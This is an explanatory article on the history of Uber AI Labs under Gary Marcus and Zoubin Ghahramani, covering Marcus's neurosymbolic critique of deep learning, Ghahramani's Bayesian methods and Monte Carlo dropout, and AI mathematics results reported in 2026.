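# Uber AI Labs under Gary Marcus and Zoubin Ghahramani

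## Who led Uber AI Labs, from its purchase in 2016 to its closure in 2020

Uber AI Labs was the central artificial intelligence research group of the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber formed it in December 2016 by buying the start-up Geometric Intelligence, and closed it in May 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, directed the lab for its first three months. Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, then led it as Uber's chief scientist.

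The founding team held different views of what a machine would need to think as broadly as a person. Marcus wanted explicit rules alongside the learning methods popular at the time. Ghahramani worked on reasoning with probabilities, and two other members, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune, took biological evolution as their model.

Machine learning means getting a program to learn a task from data instead of having a programmer write out the rules. To predict how long a car will take to arrive, for instance, an engineer can give a program the records of millions of past trips and have it adjust its internal numbers until its predictions fit them. A neural network is one kind of program that learns this way. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, each of which has a strength, or weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results,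 and passes on a new number that depends on the total. Training usually means repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring its error, and changing every weight slightly to reduce that error.

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, where each layer's output is the next layer's input. In *Uber buys Geometric Intelligence to expand its push into AI* (2016), SiliconANGLE credited deep learning with the big recent improvements in speech recognition, image recognition and translation, and said it needs a lot of data.

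Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of the mental tasks people can do, but researchers disagree about which tasks count and how well a machine must do them. A claim that AGI is near or far away therefore means little unless its author defines the term.

The two heads of the lab held these posts:

| From | Gary Marcus | Zoubin Ghahramani |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Co-founder and chief executive of Geometric Intelligence | Co-founder of Geometric Intelligence, later its chief science officer |
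| 5 December 2016 | Director of Uber AI Labs | Member of the lab, with a part-time post at Cambridge |
| 8 March 2017 | Special advisor to Uber on AI | – |
| 14 March 2017 | – | Chief scientist of Uber and head of the lab |
| 2019 | Co-founder of the robotics company Robust.AI | – |
| September 2020 | – | Member of Google Brain's leadership |
| 2021 | – | Head of Google Brain |
| April 2023 | – | Vice president of research at Google DeepMind |

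### The purchase

Marcus and Ghahramani founded Geometric Intelligence with Douglas Bemis, who had recently earned a doctorate in neurolinguistics at NYU, and Stanley, who taught computer science at the University of Central Florida. They started the company in October 2014, according to a Verge story that techyes (2016) copied. The company worked in New York on ways for machines to learn from less data, using ideas from cognitive science.

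Uber's chief product officer, Jeff Holden, announced the purchase of Geometric Intelligence on 5 December 2016 in *Founding Uber AI Labs* (2016). He also announced the new lab in San Francisco and named the start-up's 15 members as the lab's first staff. Robotics 24/7 reported in *Uber Launches AI Lab, Buys Geometric Intelligence* that an Uber spokesman declined to give the price. Marinova (2016), in *Uber Just Bought a Startup You've Never Heard Of*, wrote that the start-up had reportedly never published research or offered a product, and that its value lay in its staff, among them Ghahramani and Clune. It did have patents pending, according to TOP500's *Uber adds AI Labs division, acquires machine learning startup*.

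The lab reported to Holden, the executive in charge of Uber's products. Bloomberg Law reported in *Uber Creates AI Lab, Buying Startup Geometric Intelligence* (2016) that the lab was meant to improve the matching of drivers with passengers and develop new techniques for self-driving cars. MIT Technology Review listed more scientific aims, which climateerinvest reproduced in *Uber Launches an Artificial Intelligence Lab* (2016): machine learning that needs less data, training that uses explicit rules as well as data, and systems that explain their decisions.

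These aims could fit together. Holden argued for the lab on the grounds that moving people and things through the real world is an intelligence problem, full of complexity and uncertainty, whether the task is choosing a route or steering a car. Marcus made a more commercial argument. He told The New York Times, in a remark SiliconANGLE quoted, that for companies operating at such a scale, even a very small gain in efficiency can make an enormous difference to profit.

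Sources disagree about who led the lab. NYU's *Uber Bets on Artificial Intelligence With Acquisition and New Lab* reproduces the opening of a story that calls Marcus and Ghahramani co-directors, and SiliconANGLE also reported that both men led the group. Holden's post named only Marcus as director, and it is the better evidence because Uber assigned the title. Ghahramani was also overseas for much of the time, since he kept a part-time professorship and stayed in Cambridge until the following March. Marcus was therefore the director, though the two may well have shared the scientific direction.

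### Marcus steps down

Marcus gave up the directorship on 8 March 2017. Axios' *Wednesday's technology stories* first reported, citing unnamed sources, that he was leaving the company. Marcus then wrote on Facebook that he was going back to his family in New York and had "negotiated a new role with Uber as Special Advisor for AI", which would give him more flexibility. Axios added his account to the story, and Business Insider quoted the post in *Uber's top AI executive is the latest to step aside*.

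In February 2017 a former employee published a blog post about unpunished sexual harassment at Uber, and the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, ordered an urgent internal investigation. Marinova (2017), in *Here Are All the Executives Who Have Left Uber*, listed Marcus among seven senior departures since that order. The others included Uber's president, Jeff Jones, its head of engineering, Amit Singhal, and two people from the self-driving programme, Raffi Krikorian and Charlie Miller.

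The only evidence that Marcus's move was part of the exodus is its timing. Jones said openly that what he had seen at Uber was inconsistent with his beliefs about leadership. Brian McClendon, who ran Uber's maps and is on the same list, said he was leaving amicably to explore politics in Kansas. In the quoted post, Marcus gave his family and flexibility as his reasons. Uber did not immediately reply when Fortune asked about the nature of his departure.

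Marcus's tenure lasted 93 days, or just over three months, from 5 December 2016 to 8 March 2017. Many accounts give it as four months, including Axios and the Reuters story that ran as Fortune's *Head of Uber's Artificial Intelligence Labs Steps Down After Four Months* (2017).

### Ghahramani as chief scientist

CIOL reported after Marcus's post that the rest of the Geometric Intelligence team would carry on under Ghahramani. Uber made this formal on 14 March 2017 by appointing him its first chief scientist.

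Uber announced that Ghahramani would oversee AI Labs and lead strategy for AI and machine learning across the whole company. This job was wider than the directorship because it also covered teams outside the lab. He moved to San Francisco to do it. He took leave from the University of Cambridge, according to its *New role for Cambridge AI and machine learning expert*, and kept his professorship.

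His stated reasons for accepting were partly scientific. He wrote in the announcement that Uber's business centres on a physical world that is complex and hard to predict, and he thought his probabilistic methods were clearly useful there. He described a staff that also worked on deep learning, optimization, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

Sources disagree on when Ghahramani became chief scientist. Wikipedia's *Zoubin Ghahramani* gives 2016, the year he arrived with the purchase. Uber's newsroom list (2017) dates the announcement to 14 March 2017. Marinova (2017) agrees in *Uber Just Promoted This Machine Learning Expert to Its Chief Scientist Role*, writing on Thursday 16 March that the appointment had come on Tuesday. Axios' *Uber creates chief scientist post to plot its AI future* (2017) carries a date of December 2017, which cannot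 be right because the same story places Marcus's departure in the previous week.

Ghahramani's best-known recruit was Peter Dayan, who ran the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London and had won the 2017 Brain Prize for work on how the brain links learning to reward. Dayan had helped develop Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run. He and Ghahramani had worked together at the Gatsby Unit for over seven years. Ghahramani (2017) announced the hire on 15 November in *Welcoming Peter Dayan to Uber AI Labs* and hoped that Dayan's understanding of decision making under uncertainty would help across the business.

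A year later the group hired Jan Pedersen, whose background was much closer to products. He had been chief scientist of eBay and, before that, of core search at Microsoft. Cunningham (2018), in *Experience in AI*, introduced him as a distinguished scientist who would help Uber "navigate and grow" its work on AI. Pedersen said he looked forward to joint projects with other teams.

Ghahramani's title also expanded. By May 2019 he was chief scientist and head of AI, according to his post *Introducing the Uber Research Publications Site* (Ghahramani, 2019). ELLIS Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani* gives a later title, chief scientist and vice president (VP) for AI.

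By then he was responsible for more than research papers. In a review of the year for Uber (2019), he described "Uber AI" as a centre for both research and platforms, the shared tools used by the company's engineers. One of its teams worked on locating vehicles more precisely than satellite positioning allows, so that riders and drivers could find each other. Another built software to verify drivers' identities when they went online. A new forecasting network, GENIE, had improved predictions of demand by 12.3 percent in over 100 cities, and another tool had cut the cost of tuning models for recurring tasks by a factor of five to ten. These are the company's own figures, and he did not say what either improvement was measured against. Still, they are evidence that the group did practical work for Uber's business as well as research. The review also covered research papers and free software,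 including Pyro, a programming language for probabilistic models, and it ended with plans for 2020.

### The closure

On 18 May 2020 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick in 2017, told employees by e-mail that the company would wind down AI Labs. He cited "the necessary cost cuts and the increased focus on core", meaning Uber's ride and delivery businesses (Yuan, 2020, *Ex-Uber AI Chief Scientist Zoubin Ghahramani Joins Google Brain Leadership Team*). He also announced that Uber would close its internal incubator for new products and seek "strategic alternatives" for Uber Works, an app for finding shift work.

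Uber cut 3,000 jobs that day. It had cut 3,700 earlier in the month, and together the cuts came to about a quarter of its workforce, according to a Bloomberg report on TechCentral. The pandemic had taken away most of the ride business. Trip requests fell by 80 percent in April, and Uber lost $2.9 billion in the first quarter, as Silicon Republic reported in *Uber is closing 45 offices and cutting a further 3,000 jobs* (2020).

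Uber had lost $8.5 billion in 2019 and was already planning to spend less before the pandemic. Abril (2020), in *Uber's new plan*, quoted an analyst, James Cordwell, who thought the crisis gave the company one more reason for cuts it arguably needed anyway. A research group with long-term goals was an obvious candidate for cuts once Khosrowshahi decided to put revenue-earning services ahead of risky bets. Neither of his reasons concerned the quality of the lab's research.

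Uber kept its largest investment in AI, the Advanced Technologies Group, a self-driving car division separate from AI Labs. SiliconANGLE, in *Uber lets 3,000 more employees go* (2020), expected the division to continue despite reported layoffs there. The division had lost $499 million in 2019, even excluding certain expenses. Khosrowshahi said that autonomous vehicles had "always been a long-term investment". Less than seven months later, on 7 December 2020, news came that Uber was selling the division to a competitor, Aurora Innovation, and would take a minority stake in Aurora if the deal went through, as McIntyre (2020) reported in *Uber abandons self-driving-car program*.

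### After Uber

Clune had left for the AI company OpenAI earlier in 2020, and Stanley followed him there in June to lead a team. Ghahramani announced his departure on 1 September, and within two weeks he had joined the leadership of Google Brain, then Google's main deep learning research group, as Yuan reported. He kept his chair at Cambridge.

He started at Google as a senior research director. He became a vice president of research in 2021 and took over Google Brain, according to Wikipedia. Google Research's *Zoubin Ghahramani* still describes him as Brain's leader. He led Brain until April 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. He has since been a vice president of research there, and MIT Technology Review's *Zoubin Ghahramani*, a speaker's biography for a 2025 event, gives him the same title.

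In 2019 Marcus co-founded another company, Robust.AI, with the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others, and published *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He has since left Robust.AI and is now an emeritus professor at NYU. His public work in recent years has mostly been criticism of the AI industry, in a newsletter and another book, *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024). In May 2023 he testified on AI regulation before a US Senate subcommittee, alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

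## Gary Marcus's case that deep learning alone is not enough

Before working on artificial intelligence, Marcus studied how children learn language. As a graduate student at MIT, he searched thousands of recordings of children's speech for errors like "breaked" and "goed". Adults do not say "goed", so children are unlikely to be copying it. Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose lab he had joined, thought that children learn the rule of adding "-ed", apply it too widely, and memorize exceptions such as "went". According to MIT Technology Review's *Can This Man Make AI More Human?* (2015), this research led him to argue in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that people learn both from examples and by forming rules.

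Marcus found further evidence in infants. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of nonsense syllables in a fixed pattern, such as "la ta ta", where the second syllable repeats. The infants then recognized the pattern in entirely new syllables, so they could not have been relying on memory of particular sounds. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus counted this among the most compelling evidence that human thought manipulates symbols.

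Marcus uses "symbol manipulation" to mean operations on variables, like those in school algebra. In y = x + 2, x is a variable. Binding x to 3 gives y = 5, and the same equation works for every other number, including numbers nobody has tried. Ordinary software runs on such operations, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from weights fitted to examples during training.

Marcus wanted to supplement neural networks rather than abandon them. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) called them "one tool among many" and suggested a hybrid, usually called neurosymbolic AI, in which deep learning would handle perception and symbolic systems would handle inference and abstraction. He also wanted designers to build in some knowledge before training. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) listed ten candidates, including causality, operations over variables and a way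 to represent objects that persist over time, and regretted leaving out time itself.

### What Geometric Intelligence claimed

Geometric Intelligence was Marcus's attempt to turn these ideas into products. While running the company, he said in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions in Artificial Intelligence?* (2016) that AI should "turn back to psychology". In December 2015, he had told MIT Technology Review that the company's algorithms learned from relatively small amounts of data and could extrapolate in a crude way. He said his team had tried them on tasks where deep learning excels, and that they had done significantly better in several cases.

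He did not name the tasks or give any error rates. He also refused to describe the company's products, in case a rival such as Google learned the main idea. When Uber bought the company a year later, press reports named one program, Xprop. According to a passage that techyes copied, Xprop needed "significantly fewer examples" than deep learning to learn a new visual task, but the passage gave no number. TOP500 thought the team was developing a Bayesian approach, which updates the probabilities of hypotheses as data arrive. It wrote that such methods sometimes need only one example, but this was a claim about Bayesian methods in general, not a measurement of Xprop.

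The start-up's staff had co-authored a study of image-generating networks, a different subject. Marcus later said his team had also tested deep reinforcement learning on a slalom game and found its solutions superficial, much as other researchers had found with other games, but he gave no details of that either. Without published research, outsiders could not check whether the company's methods worked, so his case has to rest on the arguments he made in public.

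### The limits he listed in 2018

Marcus published his appraisal of deep learning in January 2018, ten months after he stepped down as director of Uber AI Labs. He presented its ten limits as limits of the systems of that time, using the phrase "thus far" in nine of the ten headings.

Marcus's first complaint was that deep learning needs too much data. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can tell at once whether any of their friends has one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and worked best with thousands or even billions of examples.

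He also thought that what the networks learned was shallow. DeepMind, Google's AI company, had trained networks to play Atari games at or above the level of human experts. But researchers at the company Vicarious found that a successor to DeepMind's system failed at the brick-breaking game Breakout when they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models that answered questions about passages of text. When they added a distracting sentence to the passages, the models' average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 percent.

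Several other limits concerned reasoning. Networks treated a sentence as a flat sequence of words instead of as nested clauses. They had trouble with any inference that went beyond the text, and they lacked a built-in way to tell a cause from a correlation. The remaining limits were mostly practical ones, since the systems were opaque, hard to combine with existing knowledge, hard to engineer with, and easy to fool. Marcus traced many of these problems to a single weakness, which he had demonstrated in 1997 on a task small enough to work through by hand.

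### The identity function

Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using the examples 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. Every training number was even and so ended in 0. The trained network copied other even numbers correctly, such as 1110, but when he gave it 1111, it produced 1110.

The reason lies in how training changes the weights. Take the simplest network, in which each of four input units connects directly to each of four output units, and call the inputs x₁ to x₄. The last output is

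y₄ = s(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b)

where the w's are weights, b is an adjustable constant, and s squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. After each example, training changes each weight by an amount proportional to the error at the output multiplied by the input on that connection:

change in wᵢ = −(learning rate) × (error signal at y₄) × xᵢ

In every training example x₄ is 0, so training never changes w₄ from its small random starting value. This is the one weight that could make the last output copy the last input. The correct value of y₄ is also always 0, and training can achieve that by making the constant b strongly negative. The last output then stays at 0 whatever the input is.

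When the input is 1111, the first three outputs give 111, because each has its own weights, which training has adjusted for copying. The last output receives a large negative total plus one small random number, so it stays at 0.

Marcus's networks also had a hidden layer, a row of units between input and output. The hidden layer does not help, because the weights leading from x₄ into it are also multiplied by 0 at every update, and the weights leading from it to the last output change only in ways that keep that output at 0. Marcus tried adding more hidden units and layers, but the network still failed on every odd number.

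A program that uses the rule f(x) = x doesn't have to learn anything specific about the last digit. It binds x to the whole input and copies it, so 1111 gives 1111 even if every earlier input was even. Marcus compared this to a microprocessor operation that shifts every bit one place, which works the same way the first time as the millionth.

The example is correct, but it proves less than it seems to, because the training pairs fit "copy the first three digits, then write 0" as well as they fit the identity rule. People choose the identity rule because they assume that all four positions work alike. A designer can build the same assumption into a network by making all the outputs share one weight and one constant, so that what the network learns from the first three digits also applies to the fourth. Convolution, a standard technique in image recognition, shares weights in this way across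 positions in a picture, and Marcus accepted that it solves a related class of problems. A simpler remedy is to include odd numbers in the training data, so that x₄ is sometimes 1 and w₄ starts to change.

### The reply from deep learning

Deep-learning researchers have largely relied on that second remedy, expecting that enough varied data will leave few cases outside the training set. Marcus wrote that with infinite data and infinite computing power there might be little need for any other technique. The best-known statement of the opposing view is "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computing power are the most effective in the end, and that building in human knowledge tends to hinder them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, debated Marcus at NYU in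 October 2017 and said that none of the ten items on Marcus's list needed to be innate.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero looked like strong support for researchers, such as LeCun, who favored building little knowledge into AI systems. It reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying human games, and DeepMind described it as starting from a blank slate. Marcus replied that DeepMind's programmers had built in a good deal of knowledge. They had supplied the rules of Go, a method for searching through possible moves and countermoves, and the fact that a position stays equivalent when the board is rotated or reflected. He also pointed out that convolution, LeCun's most famous contribution, is itself a piece of built-in knowledge.

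I think Marcus had the stronger argument about Go. Language was a harder test for him because more of his case depended on it. He argued in 2020 that Sutton's evidence came from closed tasks such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. He gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, a story in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 put the number of frogs at seventeen. Marcus wrote that systems that do not reason over explicit internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2".

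Later, larger networks with more training easily handle Marcus's examples about frogs and schmisters, although nobody built the ten elements he proposed into them.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test of reasoning than the frog example, because a new proof cannot be in the training data. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that AI was finding and proving new results, though none was yet a "world-beating breakthrough", a judgement that held for about five months.

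On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted that OpenAI had written out its results in full for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Human mathematicians were close behind, or perhaps equally far along. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had described the progress he and Levent Alpöge had made on the problem.

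The Unique Games Conjecture is a clearer case. It implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in his post *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a version for Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

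These results are hard to reconcile with what Marcus wrote in 2018 about inference and abstraction. He could answer that the model was still interpolating within a vast space of known mathematics, but if interpolation can produce a construction that was new to a specialist, being confined to it is not much of a restriction. Some of his other complaints still hold. Training still takes far more text than any child hears, and models still guess when they lack the facts. Mathematics is also easier than everyday life for a system that is often wrong but can check its work, because a proof is either valid or not.

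### Are these systems neurosymbolic?

Marcus answers that the recent successes support his view. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) argued that OpenAI and xAI were quietly moving towards the hybrid systems their field had long dismissed. In 2026 he made the same case about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, after its source code leaked. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* described a central component of 3,167 lines, much of it a large set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. When a model calls code, he wrote, "you are asking symbolic AI to do an important part of the work". He put DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof in the same category.

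He was already using this category in January 2018, when he called AlphaGo a hybrid because of its tree search. Two years later he predicted that people would soon wonder why deep learning researchers had tried for so long to do without symbols. Lean fits his description well. Its rules apply to any proof, including kinds nobody has written before, so a mathematician can trust a checked proof without trusting the network that wrote it. Aaronson reported in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that in May 2026 a later DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and formalized its proofs in Lean.

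But these systems divide the work in the opposite way from Marcus's 2018 proposal, in which networks would handle perception and symbols would handle inference and abstraction. Here the network comes up with the argument and Lean checks it. Lean's error messages can help a model find a proof, but they do not supply the idea. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes this arrangement on a smaller scale, with Claude Code completing many complex proof steps by itself and a person acting as its project manager.

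Sometimes a result had no formal version when it came out. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the forum user skybrian quoted a mathematician whose first question about a new counterexample in May 2026 was whether it had been formalized in Lean, and the answer was "no".

His definition is also too broad. Marcus himself observed that symbol-manipulating software specifies virtually all of the world's neural networks. If any surrounding code makes a system neurosymbolic, then GPT-2 was neurosymbolic too. To show that the symbolic part is responsible for a system's performance, someone would have to measure how much performance drops without it, and how much it drops when a weaker network replaces the original. Counting lines and branches is not enough, because GPT-2 running inside Claude Code's software would have all the same if-then rules and still be useless as a programmer.

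A comparison by Timothy Duggan and colleagues provides better evidence for hybrids. Marcus wrote in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that their neurosymbolic system used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival. He acknowledged that it was purpose-built, and that a general-purpose system would have to determine on its own what each situation requires.

Marcus was right that AI companies would combine networks with symbolic tools, and that the tools would make the results more reliable. He was wrong about how much abstract reasoning the networks could learn. Part of his theory would still hold if large networks have developed something like variables and rules inside their weights. He allowed for networks of that kind in 2020, but they would have developed these through training, as LeCun said they would.

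### His view of AGI

In his 2018 appraisal, Marcus associated artificial general intelligence with "human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems". He thought deep learning needed other techniques to reach that flexibility, mainly because it had no general way to go beyond its training data. By 2020 he preferred a more modest goal, "robust" intelligence, which would apply knowledge as reliably as an ordinary adult does.

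His requirements have changed little since. In a September 2025 New York Times essay, summarized in *Rethinking A.I. Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025), he asked for proper models of the world, core knowledge that a system does not have to learn from scratch, and neurosymbolic combinations of tools. On 12 May 2026, four months before the Navier-Stokes announcement, Marcus (2026) called Claude Code the biggest advance since GPT-4 and "still not AGI".

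## Zoubin Ghahramani on uncertainty and artificial general intelligence

Ghahramani saw many of the same faults in neural networks as Marcus did, but he wanted to fix them with probabilities, whereas Marcus wanted to use rules and built-in knowledge. In *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a review article for Nature, Ghahramani (2015) argued that much of what learners and intelligent systems do depends on carefully representing uncertainty as probabilities.

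Ghahramani was interested in problems where the right decision may depend on how uncertain the answer is. Deep networks were already recognizing speech and classifying images well without representing any uncertainty about their own weights, and he set such tasks aside because they come with plenty of data.

### Bayes' rule

In his 2017 Strachey Lecture, which the University of Oxford recorded, Ghahramani divided the world into things he had measured, which he called data, and everything else, which he called hypotheses. Bayes' rule connects the two:

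P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

The vertical bar means "given". P(hypothesis) is the prior, the probability someone assigns to a hypothesis before seeing the data. P(data | hypothesis) is the likelihood, which measures how well the hypothesis predicted the data. Dividing by P(data) makes the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1. The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior when more data arrive. This updating is called Bayesian inference. Ghahramani's *Bayesian non-parametrics and the probabilistic approach to modelling* (2013) treats "probabilistic" and "Bayesian" modelling as synonyms.

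Suppose a rider wants to know how often a company's cars arrive late, and starts with a uniform prior, in which every lateness rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If k of n cars are late, the posterior probability of a rate θ is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the posterior mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 3 late cars in 4 trips, the mean is 4/6, or 0.67, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.18. After 300 late cars in 400 trips, the mean is 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

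The observed share of late cars is the same in both cases, but the rider should be much more confident in the second. After four trips there is still a 19 percent chance that the true rate is below one half, while after 400 trips that chance is negligible.

The prior can matter a great deal when there is little data. A second rider, who trusts the company as if eight more cars had already come on time, would put the rate at 0.29 after the four trips and 0.73 after the 400. Henning (2026) argues more generally in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that every model contains some assumption about uncertainty, often unstated, which determines the answer where data are rare.

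### The case for probabilities

One of Ghahramani's arguments that a machine's degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability comes from betting. A system might put a 60 percent chance on a car being late and also a 60 percent chance on it being on time. It would then pay 60 pence for a bet that returns £1 if the car is late, and 60 pence for the opposite bet. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the system spends £1.20 to get £1 back. The Dutch-book theorems show that any system whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept some set of bets that is certain to lose money.

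This is a good argument for consistency, but a system can be consistent and still badly wrong. The two riders above both obey Bayes' rule, and after four trips at least one of them is far from the truth.

Ghahramani most wanted these methods to be calibrated, meaning that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the lecture, he gave the example of a car that estimates a probability of 0.1 that a pedestrian is in front of it. He wanted that number to mean that a pedestrian is there in 10 percent of such cases, so that the car could act on it. Consistency alone does not guarantee calibration. The model's assumptions also have to be roughly right, or someone has to check its probabilities against what happens.

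Bayesian inference also offers a way to choose between simple and complicated models. Ghahramani described an imaginary dispute with a colleague whose model has 17 adjustable parameters, while his has three. If she tunes all 17, she will surely fit the data better than he can. But tuning is not part of the rules of probability, so each model should be scored by the probability it gave to the data, averaged over every possible setting of its parameters.

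In the car example, one model has no adjustable settings and gives each car a probability of one half of being late. Another allows any rate from 0 to 1. Suppose the first three cars are late and the fourth is on time. The simple model gives that sequence a probability of 1/16, or 0.0625. The flexible model gives it 0.105 at its best setting but only 0.05 on average, because many of its possible rates make the sequence unlikely. The result therefore slightly favors the simple model. If 300 of 400 cars are late, the flexible model's average probability for the sequence is more than a billion billion times the simple model's.

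### Monte Carlo dropout

Ghahramani's approach is difficult to apply to a neural network, because the hypotheses are all the possible settings of its weights. A fully Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of every setting, each counted according to its posterior probability. Trying ten values for each of 20 weights would require testing 10²⁰ combinations, and modern networks have billions of weights.

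In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016), Ghahramani and his doctoral student Yarin Gal proposed a way to approximate Bayesian inference with little computation. Dropout, already a common training technique, switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same input through the network many times with different units missing, and used the average of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

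A network that predicts journey times, run four times on each route, might give 9, 10, 10 and 11 minutes for a familiar route and 4, 8, 12 and 16 for an unfamiliar one. Both sets average 10 minutes, but the standard deviation is 0.7 minutes for the first and 4.5 for the second. A complete forecast must also allow for noise, since even a perfect model could not predict every traffic light.

Gal and Ghahramani showed mathematically that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference over the weights. The method was attractive because anyone with a network already trained this way could estimate its uncertainty without training another. But the approximation can be poor. Ian Osband, in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), pointed out that with a fixed dropout rate, the spread of predictions may not shrink as data accumulate. A network could then be as uncertain after 400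 trips as after 4, unless someone retunes the rate.

### Forecasting trips at Uber

Lingxue Zhu and Nikolay Laptev applied the method to Uber's data in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* (2017). They used the daily number of completed trips over four years in eight large cities in the United States and Canada. They used the first three years for training, the next four months for tuning, and the last eight months for testing.

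Their system used one network to compress the recent history of trips into a short summary and a second to predict the next day's total from that summary. Running dropout only in the second network gave ranges so narrow that the true number fell outside them much more often than it should have. Zhu and Laptev then used dropout in the first network as well, to account for days unlike those in the training data, and added an estimate of ordinary noise. With these changes, their 95 percent ranges contained the true number about 95 percent of the time. This is good evidence of calibration, at least for daily totals in big cities with years of records.

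They also tried using the predicted ranges to detect faults in Uber's systems, counting any reading outside its range as an anomaly. People had labelled 100 series of measurements by hand and found 17 real anomalies. The system caught all 17 and raised four false alarms.

The study shows that a method Ghahramani helped invent was useful at Uber. It is weaker evidence about his lab, because Ghahramani was not an author, Zhu was a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, and the paper listed Laptev's affiliation as Uber Technologies.

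AI Labs contributed Pyro, a probabilistic programming language that it released in November 2017 and built on the deep learning library PyTorch. The user writes a program that simulates data, and Pyro works backwards from real data to the hidden quantities that could have produced them. For the late cars, the program would pick a lateness rate at random and then simulate four trips. The crudest way to infer the rate is to repeat the simulation millions of times and keep only the runs with three late cars. The rates in those runs average 0.67, which matches the result from Bayes' rule. Pyro uses much faster approximations. Ghahramani had written that deriving such calculations by hand often took months, and that automating them could cut this to minutes or seconds.

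### His statements on AGI

In his clearest forecast, made in 2015, Ghahramani wrote that the coming decade promised substantial advances in AI "based on the probabilistic framework". He did not say that those advances would amount to AGI.

When Ghahramani gave the Strachey Lecture in early 2017, he had spent three months helping to set up Uber's lab, and his host introduced him as its co-director. He called deep learning revolutionary but listed its limitations, including its need for large amounts of data and its opacity, both of which Marcus would criticize a year later. Another was that researchers could construct inputs that made a network give a wrong answer with great confidence. This worried him because he thought a system that people relied on in medicine or self-driving cars could be allowed mistakes, but not very confident ones.

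Ghahramani did not mention AGI in the lecture. He said he was driven more by automation than by a love of probability. He found it ironic that a field devoted to learning from data still employed so many well-paid people to adjust its systems by hand. One of his projects, the Automatic Statistician, searched for a good model of a data set and wrote a report on it in English. He also presented probability as an organizing principle, compatible with deep learning and even with logic, and said it was not the only way to do machine learning.

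Some of his other work concerned the future of AI but did not commit him to a view of when AGI might arrive. He was a founding deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, and he contributed to the Royal Society's 2017 report on machine learning. In 2023 he led the UK government's Future of Compute Review. Its panel recommended that Britain build an exascale supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, and give AI researchers some 3,000 high-end chips. These recommendations concerned Britain's access to computing power and are not evidence of his views on AGI.

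The most recent source is "The mathematics of AI uncertainty", a 45-minute podcast episode of 26 August 2026 with Ghahramani as the guest. His employer, Google DeepMind (2026), lists the last eight minutes as "Future research and AGI". In the episode description, the producers ask whether better handling of uncertainty could be one of the missing pieces in improving AI. The description does not include his answer, or any date or probability for AGI, so it is not evidence that he believes AGI depends on Bayesian methods or has a timeline for it.

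### Uncertainty in very large networks

AI did advance greatly in the decade after Ghahramani's 2015 forecast, but mostly through larger neural networks rather than Bayesian inference over their weights. He had cited GaussianFace, a Bayesian face recognition system, as an example that outperformed both people and deep learning, but Google's FaceNet neural network beat its score that same year.

Today's language models are also probabilistic in a broader sense, because at each step they compute a probability for every possible next word. Ghahramani made a similar point in the lecture, saying that neural networks trained in the usual way are statistical models. But the word probabilities come from a single setting of the weights, so they do not show how different the answer might have been under another setting that fitted the training data equally well. Bayesian methods are meant to capture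 that uncertainty.

The main obstacle to estimating uncertainty is the amount of computation required. Ghahramani acknowledged in 2015 that the sums involved are generally hard to compute, and in October 2026 Highfield reported in *How Science Works* that methods for estimating uncertainty were still hard to apply to networks as large as today's.

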